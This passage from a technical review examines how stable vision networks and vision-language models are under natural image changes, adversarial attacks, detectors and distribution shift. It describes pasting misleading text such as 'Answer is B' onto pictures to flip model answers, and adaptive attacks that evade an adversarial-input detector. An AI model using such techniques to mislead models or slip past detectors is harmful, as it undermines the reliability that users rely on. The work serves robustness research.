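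### Changes that provably leave the output alone

Some changes to a network's input have no effect on its output, however large they are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call them harmless perturbations in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*. Unlike benign perturbations, which preserve the correct answer, harmless ones preserve the network's output, even if people can no longer recognise the picture.

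A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A. Adding δ to the input gives A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ, so the output stays the same whenever Aδ = 0. The δ that satisfy this equation form the nullspace of A. If the layer has n inputs and m outputs, and none of its outputs is a weighted sum of the others, the nullspace has n − m dimensions. The adding readout has two inputs and one output, so its nullspace has one dimension, along (1, −1). The rotation moves the representation along this same direction.

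ResNet50's ImageNet readout turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 scores, so these activations can change in at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 independent directions without changing any score.

Nonlinear operations can also let activations change without affecting the answer. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so a value of −3 can fall to −10 or rise to −1 with no effect on later layers. Max-pooling outputs only the largest value in a group, so the smaller values can change as long as none exceeds it. Softmax gives the same output when a constant is added to all the scores. Activations recorded just before one of these operations can therefore change while those recorded just after it stay the same. This can't happen with operations that give every input a different output, such as the sigmoid function.

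Chen and colleagues confirmed the result on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Harmless perturbations changed the output by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on average, which is rounding error. Making them 32 times as strong raised the change only to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. The same increase in random noise raised the change in output from 0.12 to 5.0. In a related test, the perturbations visibly altered the pictures but left accuracy unchanged, while noise lowered it by 32 percentage points.

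In these experiments, the network's first linear layer removes the perturbation, so the later activations are as stable as the answer. The activations can be less stable than the answer only when a change passes through the early layers and disappears in a later one. The theory covers this case too, because any change in a representation can be split into a part in the next linear layer's nullspace and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part affects that layer's output. Ordinary rotations are unlikely to produce changes entirely within a nullspace, but any part of the change that lies there has no effect on the answer.

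Chen and colleagues conclude that Euclidean and cosine distance can misrepresent which inputs a network treats as alike, because both count activation changes that the network ignores. One could remove those changes before measuring the distance, but the result would apply to only one readout, because another readout has a different nullspace.

This matters for encoders whose outputs are used by many applications. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large image encoders with nine kinds of common edits, including compression and brightness changes. They found that the encoders were generally not robust and that the edits made applications built on them perform worse.

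### Testing answers and activations together

Wani and colleagues measured the stability of both answers and activations in eight vision-language models from three families: Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion, and Gemma-3 with 4 and 12 billion. The questions came from three existing collections. SEED-Bench has multiple-choice questions about pictures, MMMU has harder ones from many academic subjects, and POPE asks whether an object is present in a picture. The researchers counted the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

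The researchers recorded activations in the language model's last layer under three kinds of prompt. The first was an open question, the second listed the options and told the model to choose, and the third listed the options but asked the model to answer in its own words. For the first two, they recorded both the representation just before the answer and the average representation over the words of the answer. For the third, they recorded only the average, for a total of five extraction points.

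The main results are for the smallest Qwen3-VL model on SEED-Bench, averaged over four sets of 3,500 pictures. Movement is the cosine distance divided by the control distance, measured at the fifth extraction point, where the model answered in its own words.

| Change to the picture | Copies per picture | Flip rate | Pictures with at least one flip | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted sideways by 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 4.1% |
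| Padded or cropped by 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| Shrunk to 90% and enlarged again | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rescaled and padded | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Rotated by 30° either way | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Text naming another answer | up to 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 77.7% |
| All changes together | about 24 | 7.9% | 37.6% | not given |

The six changes are in the same order whether ranked by flip rate or by movement, so the two levels are related. But movement grows much faster than flip rate. From rotation to text, movement increases by a factor of almost nine, and flip rate by a factor of only 1.6.

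Wani and colleagues think that models often keep their answers despite large changes in their internal representations. The strongest evidence for this, the 77.7% figure, comes from pasting misleading text such as "Answer is B" onto the picture, which is not a benign perturbation, as explained earlier. The changes that better fit the definition moved the representation by less than 10% of the control distance.

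Even some of these changes are not entirely harmless. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees can change the correct answer to a question about what is left of or above something, and the sideways shifts moved a strip of the picture from one edge to the other. To rule out movement as the cause of the flipped answers, the researchers also tested changes that leave objects in place, using 100 pictures from another collection. Blur flipped 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while changes in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%. Answers are therefore unstable even when the layout stays the same, although 100 pictures is a small sample.

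The 77.7% figure also doesn't hold for every model. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the misleading text flipped 20.3% of answers, about as many as in the small Qwen model. But at the same extraction point, the text moved the representation by only 18% of the control distance, slightly less than rotation did. So two models can have almost the same flip rate while their representations move by very different amounts.

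### Did the representation move when the answer stayed?

The most direct test would separately measure how far the activations move for copies that left the answer unchanged. Wani and colleagues report only averages over all copies, but these still set some limits on that movement.

The flipped answers alone probably cannot explain the large movement for the misleading text. If the representations behind unchanged answers did not move at all, those behind flipped answers would have to move by 77.7/0.192 = 405% of the control distance on average. If those behind flipped answers moved by 200%, those behind unchanged answers would still have moved by (77.7 − 0.192 × 200)/0.808 = 49% on average.

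The averages are much less conclusive for sideways shifts. The 6.2% of copies that flipped the answer could account for the whole average movement of 4.1% if each moved by 66% of the control distance. For rotation, the corresponding figure is 72%. Activations very likely also moved in copies that kept the same answer, but we can't tell from the averages how much.

Another problem with the comparison is that the flip rate comes from the probabilities of fixed options, while the movement in the table comes from answers in the model's own words. A model could rank the same option highest both times but word its free answer differently, and the change of wording would itself move the average representation. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and say they base their conclusions about movement on three other extraction points: the two just before the answer, and the answer itself when the model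 had to choose an option. When the model had to choose, the misleading text produced a cosine distance of 0.037, compared with 0.180 for the free answers. The 0.037 is hard to interpret without a control distance for that extraction point.

One measurement, the Dirichlet energy, does separate the flips. It sums the squared differences between the vectors of neighbouring image patches, so it rises when those vectors become less alike. Rotation lowered this energy by an average of 72.7 across all copies, but by only 66.8 for copies that flipped the answer. Given the 12.2% flip rate, the copies that left the answer unchanged must have averaged a drop of about 73.6.

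Rotations that preserved the answer therefore changed this aspect of the representation at least as much as rotations that flipped it. This is better evidence of hidden change than the 77.7% figure, because rotation is closer to a benign perturbation and differences in how an answer is worded cannot affect the patch vectors. The evidence is still limited, because the changes varied widely between pictures (standard deviation about 100) and it is unclear how large a drop of 73 is relative to the energy of an unrotated picture.

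### Larger models were no more stable

Wani and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones in the same family. On SEED-Bench, at least one change flipped the answer for 37.6% of pictures in the Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, 47.6% in the one with 4 billion and 39.7% in the one with 8 billion. The share rose from 19.9% in the smaller LLaVA model to 25.5% in the larger one, and from 47.1% in the smaller Gemma model to 67.1% in the larger one. On MMMU, every larger Qwen model was less stable than the smallest.

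Some of these results are less informative than others. The largest Qwen model was affected on 54.7% of pictures, but its accuracy was only 44.1%, far below that of the smaller Qwen models. The researchers attribute this to the method of scoring the options and do not rely on that model. The smaller LLaVA model had the most stable answers, but its accuracy was 33.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that makes little use of the picture will seldom change its answer when the picture changes.

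The Gemma results allow a closer comparison. Wani and colleagues report that representations moved further in the larger model, but so did the representations of unrelated pictures. Dividing each movement by that model's own control distance removes most of the difference:

| Change to the picture | Flip rate, 4 billion | Flip rate, 12 billion | Movement, 4 billion | Movement, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
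| Shifted sideways | 9.7% | 14.5% | 10% | 11% |
| Rotated by 30° | 17.3% | 25.9% | 20% | 18% |
| Text naming another answer | 20.3% | 31.6% | 18% | 21% |

The flip rate for each change is about 1.5 times as high in the larger model, although its representations move by almost the same amount. Measuring activation sensitivity alone would have missed this difference in output-level robustness. By the margin rule, the larger model must have smaller margins relative to the movement, or its representations must move more directly towards the boundaries between answers. Wani and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, describing the boundaries as sharper but more fragile. The averages are not enough to determine which of the two causes is responsible.

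### The same pictures fail again and again

The share of pictures with at least one flip, 37.6%, depends on how many altered copies of each picture the researchers tested. They used about 24 per picture, and more copies would have produced a higher share. For the Gemma models, the number was about 30 because it also included empty boxes and random text, so their shares are not directly comparable with Qwen's.

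The answer flipped for far fewer pictures than it would if flips were independent. If each of the eight sideways shifts had an independent 6.2% chance of flipping the answer, 1 − 0.938⁸ = 40% of pictures would have at least one flip. The actual share was 16.8%. Pictures averaged 8 × 0.062 = 0.50 flips overall, so those with at least one flip averaged about three out of eight.

Some of this clustering is unsurprising, because a shift of 12 pixels resembles a shift of 16. But different kinds of change also tended to affect the same pictures. If the effects of the six kinds in the table had been independent, at least one would have changed the answer for about 64% of pictures, instead of 37.6%. Engstrom and colleagues' results show the same pattern for wrong answers. Accuracy on ImageNet was 63.4% after one random change. If errors were independent, only about 1% of pictures (0.634¹⁰) would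 be classified correctly after each of ten such changes, but 47.8% were.

The margin rule offers an explanation. If a picture's representation lies close to a boundary, many different movements can carry it across, but if the margin is large, most of them leave it on the same side. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, found this pattern in three types of network, each trained on three collections of small pictures. For each picture, they measured the share of rotated and shifted copies that the network classified correctly. Pictures with a low share lay mostly near the boundaries between classes in the layer before the readout. Their copies also tended to receive several different wrong labels instead of one.

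Zhong and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to identify fragile pictures using only the activations for the original picture. They called a picture fragile if the network misclassified more than a quarter of its versions. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pictures that were fragile with the share of fragile pictures it flagged, reached 91.4% in the best case. The original picture's activations can therefore contain information about fragility that their distance from an altered copy's activations does not.

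## Does stability under natural changes bring robustness to adversarial attack?

Stability under rotation or blur protects a network from adversarial attack only if the network is also stable under the changes an attacker can find. When a picture's representation lies close to a boundary between two answers, many harmless changes can push it across. An attacker needs only one such change and can search for it. The standard search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters the picture in small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Adversarial training uses a similar search to produce altered pictures during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

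### Average and worst-case movement

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which activation i changes with input value j. A small input change δ therefore changes the activations by about Jδ.

Every matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, called a singular value. Suppose a network has 100 input directions, with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0.1. A change of length 1, in units small enough for the approximation to hold, moves the representation by 10 along the first direction and by 0.1 along any of the others. A change in a random direction has, on average, a hundredth of its squared length along each direction, so its root-mean-square effect is

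√((10² + 99 × 0.1²) / 100) = √1.01 ≈ 1

A network with 100 singular values of 1 would have almost the same average, but its worst case would also be 1. Random noise changes both networks' activations by about the same amount, but the most damaging input change moves the first network's activations ten times as far as the second's.

A slight rotation changes the input in a direction that depends on the picture, and neither figure measures sensitivity in that direction. The rotation moves the first network's representation by only 0.1 per unit of change if its direction is perpendicular to the sensitive one, and by about 5 if the two are 60 degrees apart. Training could make the network stable under rotation by turning the sensitive direction away from the rotation's direction, while leaving the singular value at 10.

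Natural changes also cover few of the directions available to an attacker, who can change the pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph in 150,528 independent directions. For a given photograph, slight rotation, scaling, blur and shifts along two axes account for at most five of these.

### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Average and worst-case sensitivity are more closely related for a single score than for a whole representation. In a linear classifier with two labels, the gap between the two scores depends on only one direction in input space, so halving the average effect of a random change also halves the worst-case effect.

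Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to predict how close the nearest error lies. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

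Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share μ of the values lie. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives d = 0.23. The noisy copies lie at a typical distance of σ√n from the original picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values, that distance is 5.54, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. If pictures had only three pixel values, the typical distance would be 0.17, and the nearest error would lie further away than most of the noisy copies.

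Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues compared the linear prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find. They tested networks with ordinary, noise and adversarial training, and most images lay close to the prediction. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted the label "miniature poodle" at 0.246, and PGD found it at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the formula can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error when it considers just one wrong label.

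For any classifier, linear or not, at least half of the noisy copies of a correctly classified picture must lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.1, the median distance can be 0.5 or more only if the error rate in noise is at most Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. This result does not limit the distance from the clean picture to an error, but it explains why a network that still errs occasionally in noise is unlikely to withstand attack.

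Noise training and adversarial training both reduced errors on noisy inputs and increased the distance from an input to the nearest error, though noise training had the larger effect on the errors and adversarial training on the distance. This is good evidence of a link between robustness to attack and robustness to random noise, which spreads over all directions. It is much weaker evidence about robustness to rotation, because rotation does not spread over all directions.

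### How far an attack moves the activations

Ford and colleagues measured answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured activations. They treat each filter of a convolutional layer as one neuron and compare its activations for a clean picture, a, with those for an adversarial copy, a′:

neuron sensitivity = average over pictures of (1/D) × Σ |a − a′|

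The sum runs over the D positions in the filter's activation map. A sensitivity ratio, used to compare layers, divides the total change by the total size of the clean activations, Σ |a|. A ratio of 1 means the change is as large as the clean activations.

Two copies of the VGG-16 classifier were trained on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one on a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures. The attack in this table could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

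| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.1% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy in the strongest random noise | 39.9% | 79.5% |
| Sensitivity ratio, 10th convolutional layer | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity ratio, 13th convolutional layer | 1.88 | 0.66 |

Adversarial training cut the ratio in both layers by almost two thirds. In the ordinary network, the ratio grew from layer to layer, so a change too small to see in the picture became larger than the activations. With random noise, the ordinary network's ratio instead peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again.

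The comparison is partly circular because PGD searches for input changes that alter the network's answer, and the answer can't change unless the activations do. A network that resists the search will usually show smaller activation changes for that reason alone. Neuron sensitivity also differs from activation sensitivity, which uses benign perturbations. The noise tests are closer to benign conditions, and the adversarially trained network was more stable in those too. This shows that training against attack can make a network more stable under noise, but it leaves open whether stability under natural changes brings resistance to attack.

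The neurons that are most sensitive to an attack also carry much of the information that the network needs. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.95, the network resisted attack better than when they weakened the same number of less sensitive neurons, and accuracy on clean pictures was similar. With a factor of about 0.7, accuracy on clean pictures collapsed, while weakening the less sensitive neurons by the same factor had little effect.

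Suri and Evans (2020) use "neuron sensitivity" differently in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*. They keep the image fixed and measure how much one neuron's output must change to flip the answer, so a low value means high sensitivity. For a neuron just before the readout, this is the gap between the two labels' scores divided by the difference between the neuron's weights for them. For example, if the gap is 3 and the weight difference is 0.5, the output must change by 6.

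In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, an attack on the most sensitive neuron succeeded for 34.1% of images. Trying each of the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn succeeded for 99.9%, the same as ordinary PGD. By this measure, adversarially trained networks looked much like ordinary ones. Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, this suggests that adversarial training works mainly by limiting how far an attack can move the activations and less by making the readout tolerate more movement. The two studies used different networks, so the inference is tentative.

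### When invariance makes an attack easier

Exact invariance can force a classifier to rely on a feature that an attacker can easily change. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* for two classes with one picture each, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. A linear classifier that is invariant to circular shifts must give every pixel the same weight, because a shift can move any pixel to any position. It can therefore distinguish pictures only by their average brightness.

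Suppose grey has the value 0, white +1 and black −1, and the white and black dots occupy the same position in separate 32 × 32 pictures, each with 1,024 pixels. A classifier without the invariance can use that pixel alone, so an attacker must change it by 1 to reach the boundary. The shift-invariant classifier can only add up all the pixels. The sum for the white dot is 1, so the attacker can reach the boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024, which nobody would notice. The Euclidean length of this change is 1/√1,024 ≈ 0.03, about a thirtieth of what the other classifier requires.

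Singla and colleagues extend the argument to very wide neural networks, which in some simple cases also have linear boundaries. They report that shift invariance also reduces adversarial robustness for real datasets and realistic architectures. The example is extreme, since real networks can use nonlinear features that are both shift-invariant and more informative than average brightness.

Robustness to rotation can also conflict with adversarial robustness. In *Can We Have It All?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary convolutional networks and networks with built-in equivariance on progressively larger rotations and shifts. The networks became more robust to those transformations but less robust to adversarial attack. Adversarial training with progressively larger perturbations had the opposite effect, lowering robustness to rotations and shifts. Gradually introducing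 harder examples of both kinds improved both types of robustness, so the trade-off depends at least partly on how the network is trained.

The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack does not extend to all corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) sorted corruptions by the frequencies they affect. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks more robust to corruptions concentrated in high frequencies, such as random noise, but less robust to those concentrated in low frequencies, such as fog and changes in contrast. Ford and colleagues' advice to test adversarial defences on ImageNet-C is therefore useful, but an average over its 15 corruptions could hide gains on some and losses on others.

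### Which directions a network responds to

These conflicts make a single sensitivity figure inadequate, since a network can become less sensitive in some directions and more sensitive in others. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, compare networks by how their sensitivity is distributed. For a small change of length ε in direction v, the squared movement of the representation is approximately

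ε² × vᵀJᵀJv

Researchers choose a family of changes, restrict the matrix JᵀJ to the directions of those changes, and average it over many pictures. The result gives the total sensitivity to the family and shows how it is divided among the directions. In the 100-direction example, the average squared movement is 1.01, and a single direction accounts for 99% of the total.

Measuring how activations respond to small input changes can reveal differences between networks that comparing the activations themselves would miss. For instance, centered kernel alignment compares how networks represent a set of pictures relative to one another. Two networks can represent the set similarly yet respond differently to small changes in each picture.

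Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with three kinds of adversarial training (PGD, TRADES and MART). They calculated which combinations of 32 smooth distortions made the ordinary and adversarially trained networks respond most differently. They then tested these combinations on new pictures and on networks they had not used to choose them.

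The distortions still separated ordinary networks from adversarially trained ones, and did so better than random or otherwise uninformative combinations. The scores were 0.99 for PGD, 1.22 for TRADES and 1.14 for MART. PGD and TRADES networks differed by only 0.28, and PGD and MART networks hardly differed at all. Training against tiny pixel changes had therefore also altered how the networks respond to smooth distortions.

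The method picks the distortions to which the two groups of networks respond most differently and ignores those to which they respond alike, so the result does not rank the networks by stability. The result also depends on the family of distortions, since two networks that agree on smooth distortions may disagree on blur. The approximation covers only small changes, so it may not hold for a rotation of 30 degrees.

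### Straight paths through a video

The frames of a video change naturally from one to the next, and the shape of the path they trace through a layer's activations is another measure of stability. Earlier research on human vision found that people's perception follows straighter paths than the pixels do. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, tested whether networks do the same.

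Let xₜ be the representation of frame t, and let vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ be the step from the frame before. The curvature at that point is the angle between consecutive steps:

cₜ = arccos( (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (|vₜ| × |vₜ₊₁|) )

If a representation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0), the curvature is 0 degrees. If the second move is to (1, 1) instead, the curvature is 90 degrees. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves these angles unchanged. Curvature therefore measures how much the representation changes direction, not how far it moves, so a highly sensitive network could still produce a straight path.

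Harrington and colleagues showed each network 12 grayscale videos of 11 frames each, with scenes such as rippling water and a person walking through a crowd. They subtracted the curvature of each video's path through pixel space from the curvature of its path through each layer's activations. In an ordinary ResNet50, the path just before the readout was more curved than the pixel path. Adversarial training made it much straighter, and less curved than the pixel path. Richard Zhang's blur before downsampling, which makes outputs more stable when an image shifts, straightened it only slightly and left it more curved than the pixel path. Three networks with high ImageNet-C scores did not straighten the videos either.

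AlexNet was an exception, because adversarial training did not make its path much straighter than the path of the pixels, though the blur did seem to make it less curved than in the ordinary version. Harrington and colleagues suggest that AlexNet is too small to benefit fully from adversarial training.

On a separate collection of videos, the adversarially trained ResNet50 produced straighter paths (lower curvature) than the ordinary one, and its probability for the correct label varied less between frames. Among ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened the videos more were also more accurate under attack.

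But robustness to attack does not require straight paths. VOneNet, whose first layers imitate the early visual system, resists attack better than a standard convolutional network, yet its later layers made the paths much more curved. Straightening also depends on the task. Adversarially trained segmentation networks, which must follow every movement in the scene, produced paths only slightly straighter than those of ordinary segmentation networks and still more curved than those of the pixels. Harrington and colleagues conclude that the straightening comes from adversarial training rather than from robustness itself.

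### Ignoring changes that matter

So far, an attack has meant a change that alters the network's answer but not the correct one. A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct one changes, which is called excessive invariance. For example, a digit classifier that ignores rotation completely cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Their network discards no information, so they could run it backwards from its final values to a picture. Some of those values served as the label scores, and the rest had no effect on the label. The researchers combined the label scores of one picture with the remaining values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second picture but had exactly the label scores of the first. The network had kept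 the information about the visible object, but that information was not used to choose the label.

Protection against small changes can make this failure worse. Suppose a few pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a change of size 4 by the distance measure the defence uses. A network that guarantees the same answer for every change up to size 5 must then call the 8 a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such changes for networks with strong defences, including some with a mathematical guarantee. The changes fell within the guarantee, so the networks kept their answers, but people saw a different digit.

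Low activation sensitivity can therefore reflect useful stability or insensitivity to meaningful differences between pictures. Dividing by the control distance identifies a network that barely responds to anything, such as an untrained one, but it does not identify one that separates unrelated pictures well and fails to respond to the few strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. To detect that failure, a researcher has to test changes that alter the correct answer and check that the representation changes.

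### Finding what a network ignores

Researchers can search for the changes that a network ignores instead of choosing changes in advance. A model metamer is an artificial image built to produce the same representation in a chosen layer as a natural image. According to *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), Feather and colleagues showed in 2023 that metamers for the last layers of standard convolutional networks are unintelligible to people and to other networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognise.

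A metamer has to match a representation but need not look different from the original picture. Tausani and colleagues' method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches for the difference as well. It starts from a reference picture and one target unit, such as the readout unit for "cup". A generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and the search repeatedly adjusts the lists towards two goals:

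- move the representation at a chosen earlier stage as far as possible from that of the reference (stretch);
- keep the target unit's activation as close as possible to its original value (squeeze).

Reversing the goals of the search produces adversarial images, which change the earlier stage as little as possible and the target unit as much as possible. The search needs only activations, not gradients, so in principle it could also work with recordings from living neurons.

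Tausani and colleagues applied it to 77 readout units of an adversarially trained ResNet50. The reference for each unit was an artificial picture that excites it strongly, and the earlier stage was the pixels.

| Search | Average distance from the reference in pixels | Average fall in the unit's activation |
|---|---|---|
| For pictures the unit ignores | 271 | 34% |
| For adversarial pictures | 72 | 111% |

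The distances are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a fall of more than 100% means the activation became negative. A change almost four times as large had less than a third of the effect, so the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. The pictures that the unit "ignored" were also further from the reference than the rotated, shifted and rescaled copies, yet the most extreme copies lowered the activation much more. Tests with ordinary transformations would therefore have missed the changes these units tolerate best. But the tolerance was only approximate, because the activation still fell by a third.

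When the search stretched the pixels, it mainly found changes in brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to sort such pictures, made from natural photographs, into 12 categories. People recognised the pictures from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. The gap was widest for pictures made by stretching the pixels. It narrowed for later layers, because recognition fell with depth for the adversarially trained network and rose for the standard one. Adversarial training brought the network's tolerance closer to people's for simple changes, but less so for changes in viewpoint or composition.

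That pattern applies to training against perturbations with a limited Euclidean length. Other networks were trained in the same way but with a separate limit on each pixel, and they recognised the pictures consistently well or even better as depth increased. The kind of adversarial training can therefore affect what a network ignores.

### Detecting attacks by their path through the layers

If harmless and adversarial changes grow differently on their way through a network, the activations might reveal an attack. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this growth. For a picture and its altered copy, let dₖ be the squared distance between their representations at layer k, divided by the number of activations in that layer. The growth from one layer to the next is approximately

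Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

They set an upper limit for each Aₖ at three standard deviations above its mean under random crops, mirroring and random noise. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 3.6% of harmless copies exceeded the limit at one or more layers, compared with 87.5% of adversarial ones. In adversarial copies, the single largest growth accounted for 70% of the total on average. A sudden jump partway through the network therefore distinguishes adversarial copies more than how far the representation finally moves.

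A detector in use has no clean copy of the incoming picture to compare it with, so Yun and colleagues built one that needs only the picture itself. Small added networks, trained on clean pictures, reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest that the layers' activations are not related as they normally would be. The detector also transforms the picture slightly and compares the change in the network's answer with the change in its activations. It combines the two scores and flags the picture if the result exceeds a threshold.

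On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean pictures, the detector flagged 99.3% of PGD attacks and 88.9% of attacks by AutoAttack, a stronger combination of methods. Yun and colleagues then tested harmless changes at the same threshold. For random noise, they counted only pictures for which the network's answer had stayed the same.

| Harmless change | False alarms |
|---|---|
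| Random noise, strength 4/255 | 4.8% |
| Random noise, strength 8/255 | 4.5% |
| Random noise, strength 32/255 | 17.5% |
| Contrast | 4.7% |
| Brightness | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% |

The last five rows come from a separate test of shifted data. Noise of strength 8/255, the same limit as the attacks, caused no extra alarms, so the detector responds to more than the size of a change. But pixelation, which was not designed to cause errors, set off the alarm for almost four in five pictures. Setting a new threshold using pictures with the same kind of change brought false alarms back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, but this requires the operator to know which kind of change to expect.

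An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that fools the classifier without causing a jump that the detector would flag. Yun and colleagues ran such attacks on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. At the 5% threshold, the classifier and detector together withstood only 21% to 23% of the attacks, meaning that the classifier's answer stayed correct or the detector flagged the input. With an adversarially trained classifier, the share rose to more than 93%.

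## Does activation sensitivity predict errors on new kinds of data?

Networks also make errors when nobody is attacking them, often because of distribution shift. For example, a hospital with a new scanner soon has thousands of scans but no confirmed diagnoses to check its classifier against. A measure that predicts errors without labels could rank candidate networks by their likely accuracy on the new scans, or flag the individual scans that the chosen network will probably get wrong.

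To test a ranking, researchers compute the measure for many networks, or for one network on many datasets, and compare the predicted order with the order of true accuracy, which they calculate from the labels. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) does this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated. To test flagging, researchers check whether a single network makes errors more often on flagged inputs than on other inputs.

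A measure can correctly rank networks by accuracy but fail to identify which of a network's answers are wrong. Suppose one network has an activation sensitivity of 10% on every picture and gets 90% right, while another has 20% on every picture and gets 70% right. The network with lower sensitivity is more accurate, but sensitivity can't be used to tell either network's right answers from its wrong ones, because it is the same for both.

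### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, rank networks by combining the stability of their answers with their confidence. Let p be the probability that the network gives its answer for the original picture, and pₜ the probability that it gives its answer for the transformed copy. Then

effective invariance = √(p × pₜ) if the two answers are the same, and 0 if they differ

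If the network answers "dog" both times, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. If both probabilities are only 0.3, the score is 0.3. Deng and colleagues average the score over all pictures and over rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They also compute it for pictures converted to greyscale.

Confidence matters because an unsure network can look stable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common alternative, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. If a network spreads its probability almost evenly over the labels, its lists before and after an input change will be similar even if its top label changes. Similarly, untrained networks looked invariant at their softmax output in experiments by Kvinge and colleagues.

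Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet classifiers on the ordinary test pictures and seven shifted sets, which included sketches, artworks and heavily blurred photographs. They rescaled accuracy to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. Rotation invariance correlated with accuracy at 0.91 or higher on most sets and above 0.88 on the two hardest. The Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated with accuracy at −0.86 on ordinary pictures. A negative correlation is expected because low divergence means stability. On three shifted sets, the correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13.

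Effective invariance uses only the network's outputs, and it combines stability with confidence. If a network's answers and probabilities never changed under rotation, its score would be its average confidence. The researchers tested each component separately. On shifted data, average confidence did not correlate strongly with accuracy, and answer stability correlated somewhat less strongly than the combination did. Stability therefore contributes to the combined score's correlation with accuracy.

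The correlation may not hold for networks deliberately made invariant. Deng and colleagues warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not follow the trend. They also found that 14 ResNet-50 networks trained with heavy data augmentation followed it on ordinary pictures and artworks but not on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

### Perturbation response curves

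In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) use labelled training pictures instead of unlabelled new ones. They alter the pictures at many strengths and plot the network's accuracy against strength. They summarise the curve with a Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality.

Let the perturbation strength run from 0 to 1, and let C(a) be the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to a. For an ideal network that always scores 100%, C(a) = a, a straight line with area 1/2 under it. The Gi-score is the area between this line and the tested network's C(a), divided by 1/2. A low score means that perturbation reduces accuracy only slightly.

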